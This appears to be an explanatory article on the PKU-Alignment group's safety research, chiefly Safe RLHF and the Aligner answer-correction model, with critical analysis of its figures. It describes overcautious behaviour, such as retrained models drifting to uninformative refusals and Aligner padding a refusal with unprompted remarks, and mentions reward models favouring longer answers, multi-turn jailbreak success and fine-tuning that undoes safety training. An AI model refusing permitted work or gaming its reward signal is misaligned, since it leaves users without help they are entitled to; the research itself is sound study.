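# The PKU-Alignment group's research after Safe RLHF

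## Who are the PKU-Alignment group, and where did Safe RLHF leave them?

PKU-Alignment is a research group at Peking University in Beijing, led by Yaodong Yang. It works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and mostly studies large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The group became known in 2023 for Safe RLHF, a method for training a chatbot to be useful while limiting the harm in its answers, and for the large collections of labelled answers it released alongside the method. Its members have since moved on to other questions, including whether a small model can correct a large one's answers and whether safety training lasts.

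### The people and their backers

Yang worked on game theory and reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, before he moved to language models. According to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Yaodong Yang*, he worked for the insurer AIG and for Huawei's British research arm and taught at King's College London before becoming an assistant professor at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He is also chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). According to the same profile, he led the alignment work on three models from other Chinese organisations: Baichuan2, Pengcheng Naohai 33B and Hong Kong's HKGAI.

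PKU-Alignment Group is a "research interest group" under Yang's laboratory, PAIR Lab. Some papers carry the name of the Center for AI Safety and Governance, where Yang is executive director. The three have largely the same members. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* reports that Yang has secured more than 30 million RMB (roughly four million US dollars) in funding. This covers all his projects, not just alignment, and came from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the Ministry of Science and Technology, municipal science commissions and laboratories run jointly with companies.

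The group also has co-authors from companies. A researcher from the start-up Infinigence-AI co-wrote *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a safety dataset. Staff from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, Baichuan and Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group co-wrote *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

Students lead most of the papers. Jiaming Ji, by his own account a first-year doctoral student under Yang in early 2024, is first author of *PKU-SafeRLHF*, *Align Anything*, and the papers on repairing a model's answers and on whether safety training lasts. His newer homepage also lists him as a visiting scholar under Yike Guo in Hong Kong, which accounts for the Hong Kong names on the later papers. Boyuan Chen was still an undergraduate when he shared the lead on two of the group's best-known papers. Jiayi Zhou shares first authorship of *Align Anything*. Tianyi Qiu, who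 also publishes as Tianyi Alex Qiu, has left; the Foresight Institute's page *Tianyi Alex Qiu* lists him as an Anthropic AI Safety Fellow in London. Josef Dai, first author of Safe RLHF, and Juntao Dai are the same person, since Chen's *Undergraduate Research Overview* uses "Juntao" for papers that print "Josef". The ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, counts him as two co-authors on its page for *Yaodong Yang*.

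The group gives away most of what it makes, so outsiders can rerun and challenge its experiments. It has 25 code repositories on GitHub under the motto "Loves Sharing and Open-Source". Three of the four it displays first are general tools for safe reinforcement learning, the field from which Safe RLHF took its central idea. The group's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has listed 51 models.

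### The training methods it builds on

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent and 4.6 if it was 1 percent. Adjusting billions of parameters to reduce this penalty produces a system that continues text well but has no special tendency to answer questions or refuse them.

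Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same penalty but trains the model on a much smaller set of text, made up of prompts paired with good example answers. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that SFT in effect minimises the KL divergence between the model and the distribution of example answers, since the rest of the penalty depends only on the data. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all outcomes, of P × log(P/Q). It is zero when the two agree everywhere, and it grows when Q gives little probability to outcomes that are common under P.

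Writing good answers is expensive and comparing two is easier, so developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label saying which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model to many such pairs. It gives each answer a single number R, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−x). If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, that probability is 73 percent. Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), shifts the language model toward higher scores. Because the language model can learn to produce odd text that the reward model scores highly, developers subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from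 the model they started with.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the starting model and lowers that of the other. It does this by maximising log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]), where A is the preferred answer, B is the other, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. The ratio of new to old probability replaces the reward score used in RLHF.

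### Safe RLHF

If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed, well-organised reply is more helpful and a refusal is safer. An annotator who can give only one label has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and different annotators will weigh them differently. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The scheme came from the group's earlier dataset *BeaverTails* (2023), which has about 334,000 question-and-answer pairs. Agreement between annotators was modestly higher with separate judgments, at 69.0 percent on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent for a single combined label.

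Dai and colleagues trained two models from the two rankings. The reward model scores helpfulness in the usual way, and the cost model scores harm. The cost model also learns from the safety labels, so that harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below. Training then maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost. A multiplier, λ, enforces the limit. It rises when the average cost exceeds the limit, giving harm more weight in the next update, and falls when the cost is within the limit, giving helpfulness more weight. Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed weightings of reward against cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

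The group first applied the harm constraint to every answer, then relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter version. In principle, a model can therefore satisfy the constraint while giving a few very harmful answers, provided that many others are harmless.

The experiment took Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot built on Meta's first LLaMA model, through three rounds of labelling and training. Human annotators judged 53.08 percent of its answers harmful at the start and 2.45 percent at the end. Its helpfulness rose by 364 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players from their game results. The fall in harm is so large that I don't expect evaluation quirks to explain it away.

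The group assembled the test prompts itself, partly from the same red-teaming sessions (deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers) that supplied training data, so the figure applies to kinds of attack already familiar from training.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a paper from outside the group, objects that the Safe RLHF cost model learns from rankings and so must give one of two harmless answers the higher cost. The safety labels should still keep both costs below zero, but in practice they may not. The paper shows two harmless answers that the cost model scored as unsafe, which establishes that the error happens but not how often.

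The group then expanded its data with PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled jointly by people and AI models. The labels cover 19 categories of harm and three grades of severity. When Ji and colleagues used this data to run Safe RLHF on a Llama 2 version of Alpaca, the trained model beat the original on harmlessness in 94.0 percent of comparisons, compared with 63.8 percent when they used the BeaverTails data.

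### What it left open

Safe RLHF is demanding to run. Ordinary RLHF already uses four models: the one being trained, a critic that predicts its rewards, the reward model, and a frozen copy of the model from before training. Safe RLHF adds the cost model. The training changes the parameters of only one chatbot, so a developer who switches to a new one has to start again. Outsiders cannot train a model this way if its owner offers it only through a paid interface.

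The feedback also carries little information, because a preference label records which answer won but not why, and the reward model reduces it to one number. The method handled only text, and the values it taught were those the annotators held at the time of labelling. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that models trained this way absorb present-day moral blind spots and may help to entrench them, an outcome they call value lock-in.

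Of these five limits, Dai and colleagues listed only the cost. Their other limits included a shortage of good fine-tuning data and the restriction to single-turn conversations, in which the user asks once and the model answers once. They also warned that a bad actor could use their released data to train a model to be harmful, a warning that looks more significant in hindsight.

### The later work, 2024 to 2026

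The main works, by date of first release unless marked otherwise:

- February 2024: Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, train a small model to rewrite another model's answers.
- June 2024: *PKU-SafeRLHF* enlarges the safety data.
- June 2024: *Language Models Resist Alignment* makes the claim that models are "elastic" and drift back toward their pretraining behaviour.
- June 2024: *ProgressGym* uses models trained on nine centuries of text to study moral change.
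- December 2024: *Align Anything* covers text, images, audio and video, and adds written critiques to the training signal.
- March 2025: *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) carries the reward-and-cost method over to models that take in images.
- May 2025: InterMT supplies human preferences on multi-turn conversations that mix text and images.
- June 2025 (journal acceptance): Med-Aligner applies the Aligner design to medical answers.
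- November 2025: *AI Deception* surveys how AI systems come to mislead people.
- March 2026: VISA adjusts the values a model expresses while leaving the model itself alone.
- 2026 (conference publication): SafeMCP, SafeMT and a negotiation method for cross-cultural values appear at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference.

Part of this work is a connected research programme. Peking University presents BeaverTails, Safe RLHF and Aligner as one body of work, and Ji and colleagues call PKU-SafeRLHF a "sibling project" of BeaverTails and Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* and Med-Aligner are named after the earlier methods they extend. *Align Anything* also belongs to the programme, since its annotation process follows the one for PKU-SafeRLHF.

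The elasticity paper is more loosely connected. It uses the group's BeaverTails data and takes the Safe RLHF cost model as its safety score, but its question comes from other researchers' findings that a little further fine-tuning can undo safety training. If its answer is right, it matters for everything else in the list, because a harm rate of 2.45 percent describes a model as it was when training ended, and further fine-tuning could change that rate. *ProgressGym* shares some authors with the rest, and its code is under the same GitHub account, but it has little other connection to them. Manifund's page *Tianyi Alex* describes progress alignment, the idea behind *ProgressGym*, as something Qiu is "personally working on".

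The newest papers, collected on Jiaming Ji's ACL Anthology page, return to some of these limits in new ways. VISA addresses the problem that teaching a model new facts can accidentally shift its values. Much like Aligner, it keeps the base model fixed and uses a small "Value Rewriter" to edit the output. To counter the Western slant of current systems, the cross-cultural work has several models propose and revise written guidelines until all of them accept the result. This extends the concern about fixed values from changes over time to differences between places. SafeMCP deals with agents, which are models that act through outside software tools. It predicts future risks and restricts which tools an agent may acquire.

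SafeMT addresses the single-turn limitation that Dai and colleagues identified in 2023. It contains 10,000 samples of harmful dialogue with images. In tests on 17 models, attacks were more likely to succeed as the number of turns increased.

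## How does Aligner correct another model's answers?

Aligner, the group's next method after Safe RLHF, trains a second, usually smaller model to edit a chatbot's answers, leaving the chatbot itself unchanged. The chatbot is called the upstream model, and the user sees only the edited answer.

### From question to corrected answer

The upstream model first writes a complete answer to the user's question. Aligner then receives the question and answer as text and writes its own full version of the answer, which may repeat the original exactly, change a sentence or replace everything.

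Aligner is an ordinary language model. Ji and colleagues built it in three sizes from open models, using Google's Gemma-2B (2 billion parameters) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion and 13 billion). They trained it to produce a corrected answer when given the instruction "Editing the following Question-Answer pair to make it more helpful and harmless", followed by a question and its original answer. This is otherwise standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a developer who already has SFT code needs to change one line.

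Only text passes between the two models, so the upstream model can be any model that returns text, including GPT-4 or Claude 2 accessed through a paid API. The two models can also use different tokenizers, because Aligner tokenizes the answer itself. Some rival methods multiply the upstream model's next-token probabilities by those of a small adapter, so they can't be used with a service that doesn't provide those probabilities. Aligner's drawback is that every answer requires running a second model. A later variant, *Stream Aligner* (2025), corrects one sentence at a time instead of waiting for the whole answer.

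Aligner is based on the idea that correcting an answer is easier to learn than writing a good one. The upstream model supplies the facts and structure, so a small model can focus on what needs to change. The idea is plausible for safety, because removing a dangerous sentence takes little knowledge. It is less obvious for a faulty proof or a broken program, where finding the mistake may take more skill than the small model has.

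### The training loss

Call the question x, the original answer y_o and the corrected answer y_c. Write μ for Aligner and φ for its parameters. Training adjusts φ to minimise

L(φ) = −E[log μ(y_c | y_o, x)]

where E is the average over the training examples. This is the same penalty as in SFT, added up over the tokens of the correction. The one difference is that the original answer joins the question as part of what the model reads.

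Ji and colleagues derive this loss from a goal for the two models together. The upstream model, π, could give many different answers to a question, and Aligner could turn any of them into y_c. The probability that the pair ends up producing y_c is therefore a sum over all the possible upstream answers y_k:

π′(y_c | x) = Σ μ(y_c | y_k, x) × π(y_k | x)

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. But no term in it is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term. The training data supply one such term, the one for the original answer y_o. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality:

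−log π′(y_c | x) ≤ −log μ(y_c | y_o, x) − log π(y_o | x)

Averaged over the data, the left side is the SFT loss for the combined system, and the right side is an upper bound on that loss. The last term depends on the upstream model and not on φ, so minimising the bound over φ means minimising only the first term. Training therefore needs neither the upstream model's parameters nor its probabilities.

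Suppose the upstream model had three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Aligner turned them into the desired correction with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. Together, the two models would produce the correction with probability 0.24, a loss of 1.43. If the dataset contains the first answer, the upper bound on this loss is 0.92 + 0.69 = 1.61. Training can reduce only the 0.92.

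With real answers the gap is far wider. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, adds 69 to the bound. Ji and colleagues write that optimising the bound "ensures" that Aligner learns the corrections effectively. That claim is too strong, because lowering a loose bound does not necessarily lower the quantity it bounds. Their training answers also came from eight different models rather than a single π. The derivation does explain why the upstream model drops out of the training objective. Experiments are needed to determine whether an Aligner trained on the mistakes of small open models can improve GPT-4's answers.

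### Learning to copy first

Ji and colleagues begin with a warm-up that trains Aligner to copy the original answer, because editing should leave much of a decent answer unchanged. They then train it on real corrections.

The researchers compare Aligner's corrections to residual networks (ResNets), a design from image recognition. In a ResNet, a shortcut adds a block's input x to the output of its layers, F(x), so the block returns x + F(x). The layers have to learn only the change, and they can output zero if no change is useful. This made much deeper networks trainable. In the analogy, the original answer is x and Aligner's edits are F(x).

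The analogy to a ResNet is loose. A ResNet's shortcut is built into its architecture, so it copies its input perfectly before any training. Aligner has no such shortcut, so it has to generate every word it copies and can get one wrong. The warm-up trains Aligner to approximate the copying that a ResNet does by design.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ji and colleagues tried warm-ups on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 of their 50,000 examples, and no warm-up. The 10,000-example warm-up did best in most comparisons. The exceptions were on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, where Aligner's corrections of two Llama 2 chat models' answers were less helpful with that warm-up than without one.

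These gains are hard to believe. Ji and colleagues score each comparison as the share of answers that won minus the share that lost. On the harmlessness of Alpaca-7B's corrected answers to BeaverTails questions, the 1,000-example warm-up beat no warm-up by 47.1 points, and the 10,000-example warm-up beat the 1,000-example one by 44.4. Those two gains should add up to a much larger one, yet the 10,000-example warm-up beat no warm-up by only 44.3. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for any particular amount of copying practice. Ji and colleagues also say that an "implicit" warm-up works well in practice, probably because the main training data already contain examples of copying, since they kept any original answer that met their guidelines as its own correction.

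### Where the corrections came from

The training set began with 27,000 distinct questions from public sources, including Stanford's Alpaca data, chatbot conversations that users had shared online, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data. Eight open models from the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families answered them, and no model supplied more than about 17 percent of the answers. Filtering left 57,000 question-and-answer pairs. GPT-4 then revised about 56 percent of these, human annotators 35 percent and Llama2-70B-Chat 9 percent. A final quality check reduced the set to 50,000.

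The researchers instructed the two models to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible, use no outside information, and leave harmless answers alone. The human annotators first wrote a harmless answer, then used it and the original to write a correction that was also helpful.

This division of labour probably shaped what Aligner learned. Nearly two thirds of the corrections came from editors who were told to remove harmful content and add nothing new. If Aligner learned to add useful detail, it must have done so largely from the third written by humans. Ji and colleagues aim for honesty as well as helpfulness and harmlessness, but an editor who may not use outside information can hardly show a model how to fix a factual mistake.

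Developers can also train an Aligner on ordinary preference pairs, with the losing answer as the original and the winning answer as the correction. Ji and colleagues did so with the datasets HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and the group's own PKU-SafeRLHF. Such pairs suit the method less well because the winning answer is usually a separate attempt at the question, not an edit of the losing one, so they do less to train Aligner to copy from the original.

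### Three answers to one question

Take an invented case in which a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest above the front door.

One upstream model recommends waiting until dark, when the wasps are inside, and then burning the nest with petrol. A well-trained Aligner would keep the advice to wait but replace the petrol with a wasp spray that works from a distance.

Another upstream model refuses to help harm animals, so Aligner can keep almost none of its answer. Aligner has to supply the advice about darkness and sprays from its own knowledge, so the limits of a small model matter most in this case.

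A better upstream model generates instructions to wait until dusk, cover up, spray from a few metres away and call a pest controller if anyone in the house is allergic to stings. Aligner should return this answer unchanged.

In one published example, a user asked Alpaca-7B how to cause emotional trauma by physical means without being arrested, and its answer was a list that included slapping, biting and kicking. As intended, Aligner-7B, the 7-billion-parameter version, replaced the whole list with a statement that such acts are harmful and advice to talk openly instead.

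Aligner did less well at correcting a refusal. When GPT-4 declined in one line to name brothels in Tokyo, Aligner-13B produced a much longer refusal that gave the user no more of what they wanted. It added an unprompted remark about minors and a suggestion to join a community group.

Aligner can also make a good answer worse. When a user was proud of having built a shelf from odd parts, Llama2-70B-Chat replied with warm congratulations. Aligner-13B copied the first three sentences word for word, then added a rambling final sentence about lending an ear to people in need of advice. This shows that Aligner can copy and correct within one answer. Ji and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the method, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often each kind of result occurs.

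### What happens inside Aligner

Aligner changes some answers heavily and others barely at all. Ji and colleagues looked for an internal signal that controls how much it changes.

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave Aligner-7B a question and an original answer, then recorded its activations both when the output repeated the original answer and when it followed Aligner's own correction. They subtracted one set of activations from the other over many examples, then used principal component analysis to find the main direction in which the two differed. This direction is a single vector that should separate correcting from copying.

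To test it, they added multiples of the vector to Aligner's activations while it was writing. They scored each new answer by the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original answer into it, divided by the length of the original. An exact copy scores 0. Adding the vector in one direction moved the output toward plain copying, and adding it in the other produced more rewriting than normal. The average score rose almost in a straight line with the multiple (R² of about 0.93).

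This is good evidence that the vector affects how far the output departs from the original, but weaker evidence that it represents correction specifically. The score can go above 1 only if the new answer is longer than the original, and the plotted scores run up to about 4. Some of the effect must therefore be extra length, and a vector that only made Aligner wordier would produce a similar graph.

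Ji and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer's activations lined up with the vector over the first 20 tokens of output. They show two cases, one in which Aligner made a substantial correction and one in which it mostly copied the original answer. The two differed most clearly in the early layers. Ji and colleagues conclude that the early layers determine how much to correct, based on the original answer's quality, and that the middle and late layers make the correction. Two cases are weak evidence that the early layers have this role. The steering experiment adds little, because its published formula applies the vector to the whole model and not specifically to the early layers.

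### Corrections as training data

Aligner's corrections can also serve as training data. An original answer A and Aligner's improved answer A* form a preference pair in which A* is the preferred answer. A developer with access to the upstream model's parameters can train it on such pairs through RLHF or DPO, without paying people to compare answers.

This could help most when training runs over several rounds. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns from a fixed collection of answers. After a round of training, the chatbot writes differently, so the reward model has to score text unlike the answers it learned from. Its errors build up from round to round, and the chatbot may learn, for example, that longer answers earn higher scores whether or not they are safe. Aligner edits the chatbot's latest answers, so the new pairs stay close to its current behaviour.

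Ji and colleagues tested this on Alpaca2-7B, their own version of Alpaca built on Llama 2. As baselines, they trained it for three rounds with RLHF and, separately, with DPO, using the preference data that PKU-SafeRLHF provides for each round. For comparison, they trained three Aligners, one on each round's data. In each round, the matching Aligner corrected the model's current answers, and they fine-tuned the model on the resulting pairs. The model trained on these pairs became safer, and its helpfulness rose in every round. RLHF and DPO raised helpfulness but left the answers unsafe.

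The baseline may explain part of the gap. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and a model trained only on the helpfulness labels would end up helpful but unsafe. Ji and colleagues do not specify which labels the baseline used.

A separate experiment with a single round of training gave a much less favourable result. Ji and colleagues used Aligners trained on their own set of 50,000 corrections, then trained models of three sizes on the corrected answers. The corrected answer was the target in SFT and the preferred answer in a pair in RLHF and DPO. They present this as a form of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model's labels improve a stronger model. The figures compare each trained model with the same model before training, and give the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, in percentage points, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA questions.

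| Model | Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | SFT | +14.0 | +63.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | RLHF | −38.9 | +62.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | DPO | −51.3 | +57.1 |
| Alpaca2-13B | SFT | +28.4 | +59.6 |
| Alpaca2-13B | RLHF | +21.6 | +43.9 |
| Alpaca2-13B | DPO | −9.6 | +68.4 |
| Alpaca2-70B | SFT | +8.2 | +61.6 |

Every model became much less harmful. SFT also made all three more helpful, but preference training reduced helpfulness in three of the four cases, because the models drifted toward cautious answers with little information. Ji and colleagues suggest that fitting a reward model and then training against it loses more information than imitating a target directly. That doesn't fit their results well, since DPO has no separate reward model and did worse than RLHF on helpfulness both times. Unfamiliar training pairs can't explain the losses either, because the original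 answers all came from Alpaca-7B, which suffered the largest losses.

So the steady gains over three rounds may depend on details of that experiment. It used different Aligners and a different upstream model, and Ji and colleagues did not test which of these caused the difference in results.

In the earlier version of the paper, Ji and colleagues also tested whether repeating the cycle of correction and retraining would keep improving answers. They fine-tuned each of the three models on its corrected answers, had Aligner correct the new model's answers, and compared these corrections with the first set. The second set was more harmless by 10 to 12 points, but less helpful by about 12 points for the two smaller models and 50 for the 70B model. Ji and colleagues call this a consistent failure of the iterated scheme and attribute it to the retrained models' caution. Even before the second correction,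 the retrained models' answers were less helpful than the first corrections. For helpfulness, using Aligner to correct the original model's answers therefore worked better than training the model on those corrections.

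## How well does Aligner work?

Ji and colleagues tested Aligners of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on answers from 11 upstream models. Three were commercial (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2) and eight were open (three Llama 2 chat models, three Vicuna models, Alpaca-7B, and Beaver-7B, which the group had trained with Safe RLHF). They trained each Aligner once and then used it to correct answers from all 11 models. The judges found the corrected answers less harmful on average for every upstream model, but Aligner did little to improve the strongest models' accuracy.

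### The main experiment

The tests used five public datasets. Empathetic Dialogues contains messages from people in emotional situations, and DialogSum contains conversations to be summarized. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA each supplied 700 questions meant to draw out harmful answers. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

GPT-4 compared each original answer with Aligner's version and gave a first verdict with reasons. Human annotators then checked the verdict. For the two sets of safety questions, GPT-4 and the annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

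The scores are again wins minus losses, so a gain of 20 percent could mean 60 wins and 40 losses in 100 comparisons, or 20 wins and 80 ties. It doesn't mean that the answers became 20 percent more helpful.

These are the averages over all 11 upstream models, in percent. The helpfulness and harmlessness columns combine BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

| Aligner | Emotional replies | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | TruthfulQA |
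|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | +66.6 | +36.4 | +17.9 | +21.5 | +4.5 |
| 7B | +82.5 | +55.2 | +21.9 | +23.8 | +4.0 |
| 13B | +85.6 | +59.8 | +20.2 | +26.0 | +6.0 |

Ji and colleagues report an average helpfulness gain for Aligner-7B of 68.9 percent in their abstract but 21.9 percent in the body of the paper. The larger figure matches the mean for emotional replies and summaries, and the smaller one is the mean for the safety questions. The abstract pairs the 68.9 percent with a harmlessness gain of 22.8 percent (23.8 in the body), which comes from different questions. On the questions where judges scored both helpfulness and harmlessness, the two gains were about equal.

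The average for summaries also combines upstream models with very different scores. Aligner-7B averaged 72.9 percent on the eight open models and 7.8 percent on the three commercial ones.

A bigger Aligner wrote much better summaries but was only slightly better at reducing harm. That fits the idea that removing a dangerous passage takes less knowledge than improving a competent answer.

Six of the 231 individual scores were negative. On HarmfulQA questions, Aligner-7B made answers from Vicuna-33B (−1.0), Llama2-7B-Chat (−5.7) and Llama2-70B-Chat (−6.6) less helpful. The other three were GPT-4's TruthfulQA scores, at −0.5, −1.2 and −0.2 for the three sizes of Aligner. The largest of these three drops is about ten questions out of 817, so it could easily be chance. Ji and colleagues conclude from TruthfulQA that Aligner doesn't add false information, though for GPT-4 the results suggest that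 it neither adds nor removes much.

Tests with right and wrong answers show the same pattern. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, Aligner-7B improved Llama2-7B-Chat by 12.83 percent and GPT-4 by 0.11 percent. GPT-4's gain was 1.89 percent on programming problems and 0.72 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

### What the judges may have rewarded

GPT-4 wrote the largest share of the corrections used to train Aligner and was then the first judge of Aligner's answers. It may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

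To check this, Ji and colleagues ran a double-blind comparison of human and GPT-4 verdicts on Aligner-2B's corrections for four upstream models. The verdicts agreed closely. For example, when GPT-4 was the upstream model, Aligner's helpfulness gain was 12.5 percent according to GPT-4 and 14.0 percent according to the human judges. GPT-4's bias toward its own style is therefore unlikely to explain much of the result.

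Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. Correction lengthened Claude 2's average answer from 26 to 90 and GPT-4's from 80 to 128 (the paper gives no unit). Claude 2 also had by far the largest helpfulness gains on the safety questions, at 58.4 and 69.4 percent with Aligner-7B. Human judges may like long answers as much as GPT-4 does, so their agreement with it doesn't rule out length. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Aligner shortened the Llama 2 models' answers by about a quarter and still won more comparisons than it lost in most cases.

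Some of GPT-4's 26.9 percent gain in harmlessness probably reflects more thorough refusals rather than less harm. GPT-4 often declined harmful questions in a single line, and Ji and colleagues report that such refusals scored low on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Aligner raised the scores by adding explanations and warnings, but a one-line refusal already gives the user nothing dangerous, so a longer one can hardly be safer. GPT-4 was also the judge, and it was instructed to avoid ties wherever it could, which pushed it to pick a winner between two harmless answers. The gains for Alpaca-7B (47.0 and 70.7 percent) are more convincing because that model had no safety training and often gave harmful answers.

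### Comparisons with other methods

A developer could also ask the upstream model to correct itself. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, has a model revise its answers according to written principles and then trains it on the revisions. Ji and colleagues used its prompts without the training. They also tried self-critique, in which a model looks for flaws in its own answer and rewrites it.

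| Upstream model | Quality | Constitutional prompts | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | +20.0 | +26.6 | +17.5 |
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | +9.7 | +15.3 | +26.9 |
| Alpaca2-7B | Helpfulness | +20.0 | +30.1 | +36.6 |
| Alpaca2-7B | Harmlessness | +24.1 | +14.4 | +58.9 |
| Beaver-7B | Helpfulness | +5.0 | +12.8 | +15.4 |
| Beaver-7B | Harmlessness | +7.7 | −11.6 | +9.0 |
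| Llama2-13B-Chat | Helpfulness | −0.5 | +15.0 | +17.8 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Harmlessness | +27.4 | +11.1 | +19.5 |

Aligner had the best score in six of the eight comparisons. Constitutional prompts reduced harm more for Llama2-13B-Chat, and both alternatives made GPT-4 more helpful than Aligner did. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the test, and it evidently knew enough to improve its own answers. (Aligner's scores for Alpaca2-7B match the averages for Alpaca-7B in the main experiment, so either the label is wrong or the comparison mixes two upstream models.)

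Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with SFT, RLHF and DPO, then compared each result with the original Alpaca-7B corrected by Aligner. With their own 50,000 corrections as training data, Aligner led SFT by 23.1 points on helpfulness, RLHF by 24.4 and DPO by 49.1. On harmlessness, it led RLHF by 21.9 points but was about level with SFT (+0.4) and DPO (+0.1). With each of three other preference datasets, Aligner beat RLHF and DPO on both measures, by between 3.4 and 33.3 points.

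The comparison with SFT may make Aligner look better than it is. Both were trained for three passes over the data, but Aligner's learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, was 20 times higher, so the SFT baseline may have learned too little. All these comparisons also test two models, Aligner and the model whose answers it corrects, against one.

Aligner's most noticed result came from AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The score is the model's win rate, adjusted for answer length. Aligner-2B raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 55.0 to 58.3 percent, ahead of GPT-4o at 57.5. According to AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the reference model in this version of the test.

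The lead over GPT-4o means little, because GPT-4o's score has a standard error of 1.47 points, nearly twice the gap, according to Wizwand's *Instruction Following on AlpacaEval LC 2.0*, a page that collects benchmark scores. The gain of 3.3 points over GPT-4 Turbo alone is better evidence that a 2B model can improve a strong model's answers, since both sets of answers were to the same questions. But the leaderboard consists mainly of simple instructions and doesn't measure safety. It also carries a warning that its judges may favour models trained on GPT-4's output, as Aligner was. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o date from 2024 and most of the other upstream models from 2023, and developers have since released far stronger models.

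### What Aligner costs

Ji and colleagues state that, for a 70B model, DPO takes 11.25 times as many training resources as Aligner-7B, and RLHF takes 22.5 times as many. They calculated these figures rather than measuring them, and the figures match a simple count of memory. A model in training can need about eight times the memory of a frozen model of the same size, because the computer must also store the intermediate quantities used to update it. If a model in training counts as 1, a frozen one counts as 1/8. DPO trains one model and keeps one frozen copy, which gives 1 + 1/8 = 1.125. RLHF trains two models (the chatbot and the critic) and keeps two frozen, which gives 2 + 2/8 = 2.25. Multiplying these totals by ten, the size of the upstream model divided by the size of Aligner, gives the stated figures.

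For a 7B upstream model, DPO needs only 1.125 times Aligner's resources, so most of the saving comes from training a smaller model. The RLHF figure is also based on four models of the same size, although developers can use a smaller reward model and critic.

Running Aligner on every answer gradually uses up this saving. A rough estimate of how long that takes can assume 50,000 preference pairs of 400 tokens each and three passes over the data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes two. Training a 70B model with DPO would then take about 3 × 10¹⁹ more operations than training Aligner-7B. If Aligner reads 200 tokens and writes 200 for each answer, it uses up the saving after five or six million answers. A service with a million questions a day would reach that number within a week, while a specialist tool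 with few users might never reach it. A developer who often changes upstream models would save again with each change, provided that the same Aligner still helps the new model.

Users also have to wait longer, because Aligner can't begin until the upstream model has finished. Ji and colleagues consider the delay tolerable and suggest pairing Aligner with a small upstream model instead of a large one. Llama2-7B-Chat with Aligner-7B did better than Llama2-13B-Chat, which has about as many parameters as the pair. Llama2-13B-Chat with Aligner-13B did slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat, but the pair has little more than a third as many parameters.

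### Correcting one sentence at a time

In January 2025 the group released *Stream Aligner*, which reduces the wait and gives the upstream model a larger part in the correction. The upstream model writes one sentence, and a small model copies or rewrites it. The upstream model then continues from the corrected text, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

If a model makes an arithmetic error in the second line of a solution, the original Aligner receives the whole faulty solution and has to redo everything that follows from it. Stream Aligner only has to correct the second line, and the stronger upstream model then writes the rest.

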